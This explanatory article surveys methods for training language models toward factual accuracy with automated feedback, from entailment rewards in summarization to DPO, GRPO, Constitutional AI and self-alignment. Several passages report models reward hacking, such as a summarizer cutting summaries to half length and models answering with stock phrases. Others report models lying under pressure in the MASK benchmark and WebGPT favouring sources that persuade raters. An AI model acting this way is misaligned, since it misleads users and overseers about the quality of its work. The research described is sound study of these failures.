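# Reinforcement learning from automated feedback for factual accuracy, and the foundations of self-alignment

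## What is automated feedback for factual accuracy?

Automated feedback for factual accuracy is a family of training methods that aim to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, without asking people to check the model's answers. A program scores the answers for truth, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a fact checker that consults Wikipedia, from another language model, or from the trained model's own confidence. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Llama-2, an open model from Meta. In short biographies, about 10% of the resulting model's claims were wrong, compared with 25% for Meta's own chat version.

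Newer models still have this problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots gave misinformation when its staff asked about false claims circulating online. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now weights accuracy and non-hallucination separately in its index of model capability, because a model can answer many questions correctly and still invent answers when it lacks the information.

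### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Factuality is how well a model's statements agree with the facts. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist contains a factual error, because he plays the cello. Researchers usually measure factuality by checking statements against a reference such as Wikipedia or web search results, so a true statement missing from the reference can count as an error.

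Faithfulness is agreement between a model's text and a source document supplied with the prompt, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a newspaper article wrongly says Ma was born in Lyon. A summary that repeats this is faithful, even though it is false. Silently correcting the city to Paris would make the summary true but unfaithful. Tian and colleagues point out that researchers on summarization and translation often use "hallucination" for text the source doesn't support, even when it is correct.

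A model is honest when what it states matches what it internally represents as true. Suppose a model says, when asked plainly, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, but writes in draft campaign material that it was below 5%. The draft is dishonest, even if the plain answer was wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests models this way, using one prompt that creates pressure to lie and several neutral ones that elicit the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

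Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers about birthplaces, each with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are right, it is calibrated even though the other 30 are wrong.

*Truthful AI* (2021) formally defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, undeluded if everything it believes is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Neither property is enough alone, because an honest system can state false beliefs and an undeluded one can lie. A system that has no beliefs and states nothing meets all three definitions, so any training for truth also has to keep the model informative.

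### Why next-word training does not aim at truth

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give a high probability to each next word in a huge corpus. Its loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that passage. A low loss means the model is good at predicting what people write, so favoring true statements lowers the loss only to the extent that people write true things.

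Tian and colleagues illustrate the gap between low loss and factual accuracy with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the corpus contains any other reply, because it gives almost no probability to other wordings. A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. It will sometimes name the wrong continent, but its loss is much lower, so training by prediction favors it. As an illustration, suppose the corpus reads "He was born in Paris". If the first model gives that sentence a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8, and if the second gives it one in a hundred, its loss is 4.6.

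Cleaner data would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on errors for a model trained on a corpus without a single falsehood. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting a mixture of valid and invalid statements. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts as valid whatever it gives more than a threshold probability. The bound then reads, roughly:

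$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{rate of sorting errors}$$

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model is calibrated in a certain sense, as models tend to be after pretraining. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern links a name to a date, so a model is bad at telling right dates from wrong ones and even worse at generating right ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived this special case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three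 different wrong dates.

The theorem's bound applies only to models fitted to the distribution of language, so later training with a different objective can push the error rate below it. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no factual errors, though it predicts text very poorly.

An obvious candidate for that objective is a reward that penalizes false statements, but such a reward is hard to compute. Tian and colleagues cite estimates that a professional takes about 9 minutes to check one model-written biography, and that annotating 505 of them costs about $2,000. The estimates come from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who introduced *FActScore*, a test that scores biographies claim by claim against Wikipedia. They paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, which came to $4 per biography. Two people checking the same text agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on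 which model had written it.

Human checking at four dollars per biography is affordable for a test but too expensive for training. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 355 people, so having people check them all would have cost about $14,000 for one half of a small experiment. Methods that score new responses throughout training need far more checking. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, sampled 64 responses to each question. At four dollars per response, checking that many would cost $256 each time a prompt was used.

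Automated checkers cost less than human annotators but make more mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) puts the automated version of FActScore at about two cents and 40 seconds per response. SAFE, which runs several web searches for each claim, costs 49 cents and takes almost 29 minutes. On 786 claims from biographies, FActScore agreed with human annotators 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. Part of FActScore's shortfall arose because it used only Wikipedia, while the annotators could search the whole internet. During training, however, a model receives the checker's verdict even when it is wrong.

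### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ assigns each response a number. For factual accuracy the number is often factual precision, the share of the response's atomic claims that the checker judges correct. An atomic claim is a short statement with one piece of information, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris". Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

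$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, d_\theta(x,y) \,\right]$$

Here $d_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is normally the policy before this stage of training. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

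The penalty is needed because no reward is perfect. If the reward is factual precision alone, a one-sentence biography containing a single safe fact gets the maximum score, and a policy trained without the penalty could end up writing nothing else. This would be reward hacking, where the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two more reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, so the penalty keeps the policy close to that kind of text, and it also keeps responses varied.

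The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model assigns the same probability to two biographies with precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the first $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the second. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.2.

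Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from this formula and reads it backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, one can recover that reward from the policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now compare two responses to the same prompt. The extra term cancels, and only the two log-ratios remain. DPO's training data are preference pairs, each with a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues assume, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting the policy to the observed preferences gives a loss that depends only on the log-ratios $d_\theta$ of the two responses:

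$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, d_\theta(x,y_w) \;-\; \beta\, d_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

In one example pair of biographies, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the more accurate biography has risen by 2 since training began and that of the less accurate one has fallen by 1, so the log-ratios are +2 and −1. The margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55, down from $\log 2$, about 0.69, at the start, when both log-ratios were zero. The margin also affects the size of the next update, which is scaled by a weight of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore have less and less influence. The loss has no term for truth, so the same code would make a model wordier if the labels favoured long answers.

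Authors disagree about whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. It trains on responses collected beforehand and samples none from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also distinguishes it from reinforcement learning. Yet Tian and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the DPO paper, describe it as "preference-based RL", and *DeepSeekMath* includes even plain supervised fine-tuning among "direct or simplified RL techniques". Many authors use the term in this wider sense, with some justification, because DPO optimizes the same KL-penalized objective as the older methods.

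Whether training is offline or online affects results more than what the method is called. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand, as standard DPO does, while online training scores new responses from the policy as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared offline and online versions of one simple method, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from the model that produced the stored answers. The tasks were math problems, whose answers a program can check almost perfectly, so some caution is needed in applying the result to factual claims.

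The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the online method that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use to train models on factual questions. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A cap limits the size of each step, and the KL penalty enters the loss directly. The previous standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network, often as large as the policy, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

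Suppose four biographies have precisions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Precisions of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 give exactly the same advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists this among GRPO's biases, because a smaller spread within a group increases the advantages. This matters with an automated fact checker because a gap of 0.02 can be a single misjudged claim in a response of fifty. When all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal for that group.

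In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO training made the most common answer among many samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The model had become better at favouring right answers it could already produce. By the same logic, a reward can teach a model to stop guessing a birthday it never learned, but is unlikely to teach it the date.

### Where the feedback comes from

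None of these formulas specifies the origin of the reward or the preference label. There are five main sources.

- People, who check claims or choose between two responses. They are the usual yardstick for the other sources, at the prices given above.
- An outside reference. A program splits the response into atomic claims and looks for support in Wikipedia or search results. This is reference-based scoring, and it needs a good document on the topic, which Tian and colleagues expect to be a problem in niche subjects.
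- Another model, which picks the better response or gives a grade, sometimes with a short written rubric as the only human contribution. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).
- The model's own answers. One can ask the model whether a proposed answer is true (self-evaluation), or put the same question to it many times and take the share of the most common answer as its confidence. Scoring of this sort is reference-free. It works only as far as the model is calibrated, and an error that the model repeats every time gets top marks.
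- The model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these carry signals about factual accuracy, and a probe, a small classifier trained on them, can turn the signal into a score.

Real systems combine several of these. Automated FActScore uses Wikipedia as an outside reference, but it relies on one language model to extract the claims and another to judge whether Wikipedia supports them.

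Self-alignment means training a model towards a desired behaviour with feedback produced mainly by the model itself, though the model's share of that feedback can vary widely. Tian and colleagues built a reference-free version of their method that relies on model confidence instead of human labels or Wikipedia. But they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the prompts, extract the claims and rephrase each claim as a question. They also measured confidence using answers sampled from Llama-1, even when they were training Llama-2.

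That outside help improved accuracy on biographies but not on medical questions. In one comparison, a simple program that picks out names and other entities replaced GPT-3.5's claim extraction, and the model regenerated those entities instead. The share of correct claims in biographies was 69% with the simple program and 84% with GPT-3.5, while on medical questions both versions reached 67%. A system is more self-aligned the more steps its model carries out itself: writing the prompts, splitting up the answers, judging the claims, and turning the judgements into a reward.

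## How was automated feedback first used to keep summaries true to their source?

Researchers first used automated checks to train models for accuracy in text summarization, because a program can compare a summary with its article. These checks measure faithfulness, which the papers usually call "factual consistency" or "factual correctness". The first rewards of this kind compared a model's summary with one written by a person. Later rewards, including the one in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), compared the model's summary with the article itself.

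Summarization systems needed automated feedback because their summaries often contained claims that the source did not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles against the originals. More than 70% of the summaries from each of the four systems tested contained something the article did not support. The best system added outside material in 64% of its summaries and misrepresented the article's own content in 17%. Over 90% of its unsupported material was also false.

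The standard score for summaries, ROUGE, misses many of these errors. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person, so a single wrong name or a missing "not" barely lowers the score.

### Rewards from entailment and question answering

A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, used one to correct a reward that scored video captions by their word overlap with a reference caption. One sampled caption described a man and a whale in a swimming pool, where the reference had a man and a woman. Its overlap score was high, but the classifier gave it an entailment probability of 0.02. The corrected reward subtracted a fixed penalty whenever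 this probability fell below about a third. Raters found captions from the corrected reward more relevant than those from the uncorrected reward in 18.4% of comparisons and less relevant in 11.6%, with the rest tied.

A year later the same researchers applied the idea to news. The reward that Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, designed for a summary $y$ with $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ was

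$$r_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\text{length of } y}{\text{length of reference}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{reference entails } s_i)$$

The length factor corrects for the misleadingly high entailment scores that very short sentences got. A summary half as long as the reference with an average entailment probability of 0.9 earns 0.45, less than a full-length summary with an average of 0.6.

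Pasunuru and Bansal used the reference summary as the premise. They reasoned that the article entails the reference, so whatever follows from the reference also follows from the article. This argument fails if the reference contains unsupported claims. They also tried using the full article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short premises.

During training, the model wrote two summaries of each article, one sampled at random and one made of its most likely words. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher reward and less likely otherwise. Ordinary next-word training continued alongside this to keep the text readable. The average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, but a reward based on ROUGE alone had raised it to 28.2%. Maynez and colleagues later pointed out that early work with such rewards never tested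 whether the summaries became more faithful.

Other rewards were based on question answering. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) turned each sentence of the reference into a question about a name or keyword, and rewarded summaries that contained enough to answer it. This rewards including important content but does not penalize false additions. Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) therefore drew questions from both the reference and the new summary, as Roit and colleagues describe. The first set shows what the summary left out, and the second shows where it conflicts with the reference. For example, if the summary gives a politician's age at death as 87 and the reference gives it as 92, a question about her age reveals the error.

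A question-answering check can locate the wrong detail, whereas an entailment classifier gives one result for the whole text. But errors can arise in generating the questions, answering them or comparing the answers. In the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues, question-answering scores correlated at only 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for entailment and at most 0.20 for ROUGE. One unfaithful summary attributed a coal mine's collapse to "the loss of a coal mine", yet it passed the question of what type of mine had collapsed.

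### Checking facts in radiology reports

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, worked on chest X-ray reports, where the facts are few and fairly unambiguous. A radiologist describes the X-ray in detail and then writes a short summary, which the model had to produce from the description. About 30% of an earlier model's summaries had contained factual errors. In one example, a summary that wrongly denied a collapsed lung had a ROUGE score of 0.77, while a correct one scored 0.44.

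Their reward relied on CheXpert, a rule-based program that reads a radiology report and records which of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, are present. It turns the reference summary into a list of values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and the model's summary into a list $\hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{v}_m$. The factual accuracy score is the share of entries that match:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

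The published results cover nine of the observations. If the reference includes a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, and the model's summary includes only the fluid, eight of nine entries match and $s$ is about 0.89. An invented condition lowers $s$ as much as a missed one. The full reward was a weighted sum of $s$ and ROUGE, again combined with next-word training.

Most conditions are absent from most reports, so a summary that mentions nothing can still match many entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluated summaries with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms for each condition, and averaged it over conditions. On reports from Stanford's hospital, the factual reward raised F1 from 55.9 to 65.9. The ROUGE reward alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 63.2, and the two together reached 64.5. The three ranked in the same order on reports from a Rhode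 Island hospital.

The word-overlap reward probably improved factual correctness so much because next-word training had taught the model to rely on safe stock phrases. The model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, whatever the X-ray showed, compared with 17% for radiologists. After training with both rewards, it used the phrase in 24%. Each reward favours naming the actual findings over repeating a stock phrase.

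CheXpert supplied both the reward and the F1 score, so an independent check was important. Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the summaries from the model trained with both rewards as more correct than the original model's in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. Against human-written summaries, they rated the new model's as more correct in 23% and less correct in 28%, which is close to parity. But they rated the new model's summaries as less fluent than the original model's in 33% of comparisons and more fluent in only 7%.

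The method works only where a program can list the relevant facts in advance, and news articles have no such list. Even in radiology, CheXpert's labels record only whether a condition is present, so the reward doesn't penalize errors such as a wrong adjective.

### Replacing the reference with the article

The next obstacle was the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues worked mainly with XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had studied. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. Journalists often put a full name or a date in the opening sentence and do not repeat it. Maynez and colleagues found only 23.1% of these references faithful to the remaining text. Rewarding a model for matching such references therefore encourages it to guess details that are missing from the source.

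Using the article as the premise avoids this, but early classifiers were not good enough. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that they had been trained on premises of a few sentences at most and tended to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports that classifiers were better at picking the correct summary when they were also trained on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. *TRUE* (2022) compared 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets and found that large entailment classifiers were among the strongest, along with question-answering methods, which had improved a lot by then. All the methods still struggled with long inputs.

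Roit and colleagues took their classifier from that project. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model, trained on ANLI. They call their method reinforcement learning from entailment feedback, or RLEF.

### How RLEF works

Training starts from a summarizer, also based on T5, that has already learned from XSum's reference summaries in the usual way. A frozen copy of it, the anchor, plays the part of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ described earlier. Each round then has three steps:

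1. The current policy writes summaries for a batch of articles.
2. The classifier receives each article $x$ as premise and the summary $y$ as hypothesis, and returns the probability of entailment, $p(x,y)$. The program also computes the log-ratio $d_\theta(x,y)$, the policy's drift from the anchor on that summary.
3. The policy's parameters change so that summaries with a higher combined reward become more likely. As in PPO, a second network supplies the expected reward for comparison.

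The combined reward for a finished summary is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log p(x,y) \;-\; \alpha\, d_\theta(x,y)$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances entailment against staying close to the anchor. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives the earlier KL-penalized objective with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The formula doesn't include a reference summary, so this stage can use articles that nobody has summarized.

Suppose the policy could replace a summary that has an entailment probability of 0.5 with one that has 0.95. The logarithm of the probability rises by $\log(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.64$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this adds $0.9 \times 0.64 \approx 0.58$ to the reward, while each nat of drift (a unit of natural logarithm) subtracts 0.1. The gain offsets about 5.8 nats, so the policy could make the better summary about 320 times as likely as the anchor makes it before the penalty cancels the gain. At $\alpha = 0.2$,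 the gain offsets only 2.6 nats, a factor of about 13.

By the earlier formula, the best policy under this reward multiplies the anchor's probability for each summary by $p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ and then rescales. The exponent is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the weaker penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly eliminates summaries that the classifier scores low.

### What changed on XSum

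Roit and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter summarizer at both settings. The weakly regularized version, with $\alpha = 0.1$, also sampled more varied summaries during training, so the two versions differ in more than $\alpha$. For 100 test articles, three people rated each summary by answering yes-or-no questions. To rate attribution, they judged whether the article supported the whole summary, and they had to answer "no" for even a slight deviation.

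| Measure | Before RLEF | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Captures the main idea, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 | – |
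| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |

The share of summaries that raters found fully supported doubled at the weaker setting, a change far outside the margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, fell, but this is weak evidence of lower quality. Only 23.6% of the references passed the same attribution test, so a model that stops imitating them should lose some overlap.

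The classifier was also much more useful as a reward than as a filter. Roit and colleagues used it to discard the 40% of training examples whose reference summaries it classified as unsupported, then trained a model on the rest in the ordinary way. Raters found 31.3% of that model's summaries fully supported, barely more than without filtering.

### Early signs of later problems

The 94.7% figure came from the same classifier that supplied the reward. After training, the classifier rejected about 5% of the summaries, while human raters gave negative answers on attribution 43% of the time. The summaries had still improved, as shown by the human ratings and by a separate question-answering measure, not used in the reward, that rose from 41.1 to 54.8. But the classifier now found few errors to penalize, and the policy cannot learn to avoid errors that the classifier does not detect.

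Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the fault was a small detail that was not in the article, typically a name, number, place or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The researchers suspect that the classifier sometimes relies on knowledge from its training instead of the article.

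The summaries also became shorter and vaguer. In 27 of 60 cases where the classifier's verdict flipped during training, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it used a broader description, so astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". This did no visible harm to one-sentence news summaries, which raters found better at capturing the main idea. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further and hacked the reward by cutting its summaries to half the length of the references. Reward hacking of this kind becomes a larger problem in long answers.

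Copying was a milder issue. Maynez and colleagues had warned in 2020 that an entailment score is easy to game, because an article always entails its own first sentence. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but the copied stretches were still about one word long on average. The model was therefore using more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole sentences.

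### Why the method needs a source document

An entailment reward requires a premise, which in summarization is the source document. A request for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma contains little more than his name. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the premise is true. *TRUE* deliberately considers only consistency with a given text, on the grounds that this is a better-defined task than judging truth against the world.

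Rewards of this kind are still used where a source is available. *GRACE* (2026) applies one to each step of a model's reasoning about supplied documents. Training a small model on correct answers alone lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, while adding the step-by-step reward raised it to 74.6. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) has the model retrieve its own medical evidence, which gives it some control over the premise. The model could then raise its reward by citing many documents for each claim, since one might happen to support it, so the training also has to discourage excessive retrieval.

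## How did a model's judgement come to replace human preference labels?

Between 2022 and 2024, language models took over much of the human work of choosing the better of two responses. Researchers first used a model's choices to make chatbots less harmful, then used them to improve summaries and general helpfulness, and finally had a model grade its own answers. None of these projects made factual accuracy the main target of the reward, although the earlier work with human feedback had come closer to doing so.

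### Raters who checked answers against sources

Two question-answering systems had no source document to work from, so they quoted web pages to give human raters something to check. Both used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model's scores are then used to train the policy or to pick the best of several answers.

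In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser by showing it about 6,000 human demonstrations. The model searched, followed links, collected quotations and wrote an answer from them. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but only their overall verdicts were used in training. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

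The quotations let raters check whether sources supported an answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true. Even so, raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so Nakano and colleagues didn't measure their frequency directly. They also warned that the reward encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, whether or not these represent the evidence fairly. In one test, WebGPT relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

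*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to support it, and they also chose between pairs of answers. On a filtered set of factual questions, 80% of the best version's answers passed both tests.

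But a supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that 59.3% of its answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The required format made this mistake hard to avoid, because few web pages include a denial that the drink makes people grow wings.

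GopherCite's reward model needed 33,242 rated pairs, and a new training goal usually means collecting new ones.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for one goal, harmlessness. Their "constitution" was a short list of written principles. The team at Anthropic began with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, but which would also help with harmful requests. Training then took five steps:

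1. The helpful model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a model wrote another 140,335.
2. The same model criticizes its answer in light of a principle, such as one against dangerous or illegal content, and rewrites the answer. It does this four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. A pretrained model learns from the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
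4. This new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model sees them as options A and B, together with a principle from a second list of 16, and its probabilities for the two letters become the preference label.
5. A reward model learns from these 182,831 AI comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the model from step 3 to score well on it.

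The labels in step 4 are probabilities, which preserves some of the feedback model's uncertainty. Suppose it gives A a log-probability of −0.4 and B one of −1.4. The label for A is then

$$p = \frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4}+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.73$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, the reward model fits this label exactly when the two rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.0 here. A label of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6. Such extreme labels became common when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually committed it to one option. Bai and colleagues therefore limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the gap at about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

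Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. These models almost never dodged sensitive questions, and explained their objections instead. Training for too long led to reward hacking, and the models answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The method did much less for honesty and factual accuracy. None of its 16 principles for criticism concerns truth, and only two of its 16 principles for labelling include the word "honest", both times alongside "helpful" and "harmless". The main results are crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they include no factual benchmark for the trained models. Explaining a refusal is arguably more honest than giving a canned excuse, but it doesn't make the model's other statements more accurate.

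The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. A model can remove dangerous advice without diagnosing the problem correctly, but if it wrongly criticizes a correct date, the rewrite adds an error. This also suggests that the recipe would transfer poorly to facts.

### Does the judge need to be better than the model it trains?

Constitutional AI combined human and AI labels, so it left open how well AI labels work alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared the two kinds of label. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of responses, and the smallest version served as the policy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the labeller first reasoned about coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gave the probability that each summary was the better one. Models tend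 to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each 50% of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They noticed a few cases where the policy trained on human labels invented a detail, such as the poster's age, and the policy trained on AI labels did not. But when annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the scores didn't differ significantly. Even a clear difference would have shown only how faithful the summaries were to the original post, which the labeller could check.

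More surprisingly, training also improved the summaries when the labeller was no larger than the policy. With the smallest PaLM 2 in both roles, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. The labeller and policy were not quite identical, because the policy had also been trained on Reddit summaries.

Lee and colleagues then removed this difference in a test on helpful dialogue. The judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, and it scored each response directly, with no reward model in between. It gave a probability to every grade from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average grade:

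$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Evaluators preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve on feedback from itself, at least in helpfulness.

The small labeller agreed with human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large one. Training still worked, probably because many of the small labeller's mistakes were close to random and a reward model averages over thousands of labels. If the errors were fully independent, a majority vote over 101 labels, each with a 62.7% chance of being right, would be right more than 99% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the labeller makes every time, and mistaken beliefs about facts often cause such errors.

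### Models that write and grade their own training data

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used no preference labels. They turned LLaMA-65B, a pretrained model from Meta, into an assistant called Dromedary using fewer than 300 lines of human writing. LLaMA first expanded 195 seed prompts into a large set of new ones, then answered these with 16 principles and five worked examples in its context. In one example, a user asks who is US president in 2025, and the assistant's "internal thoughts" cite its 2021 knowledge cutoff and the rules on candor and dated knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers alone, so that it would follow the principles without seeing them. A final round of training made its answers longer.

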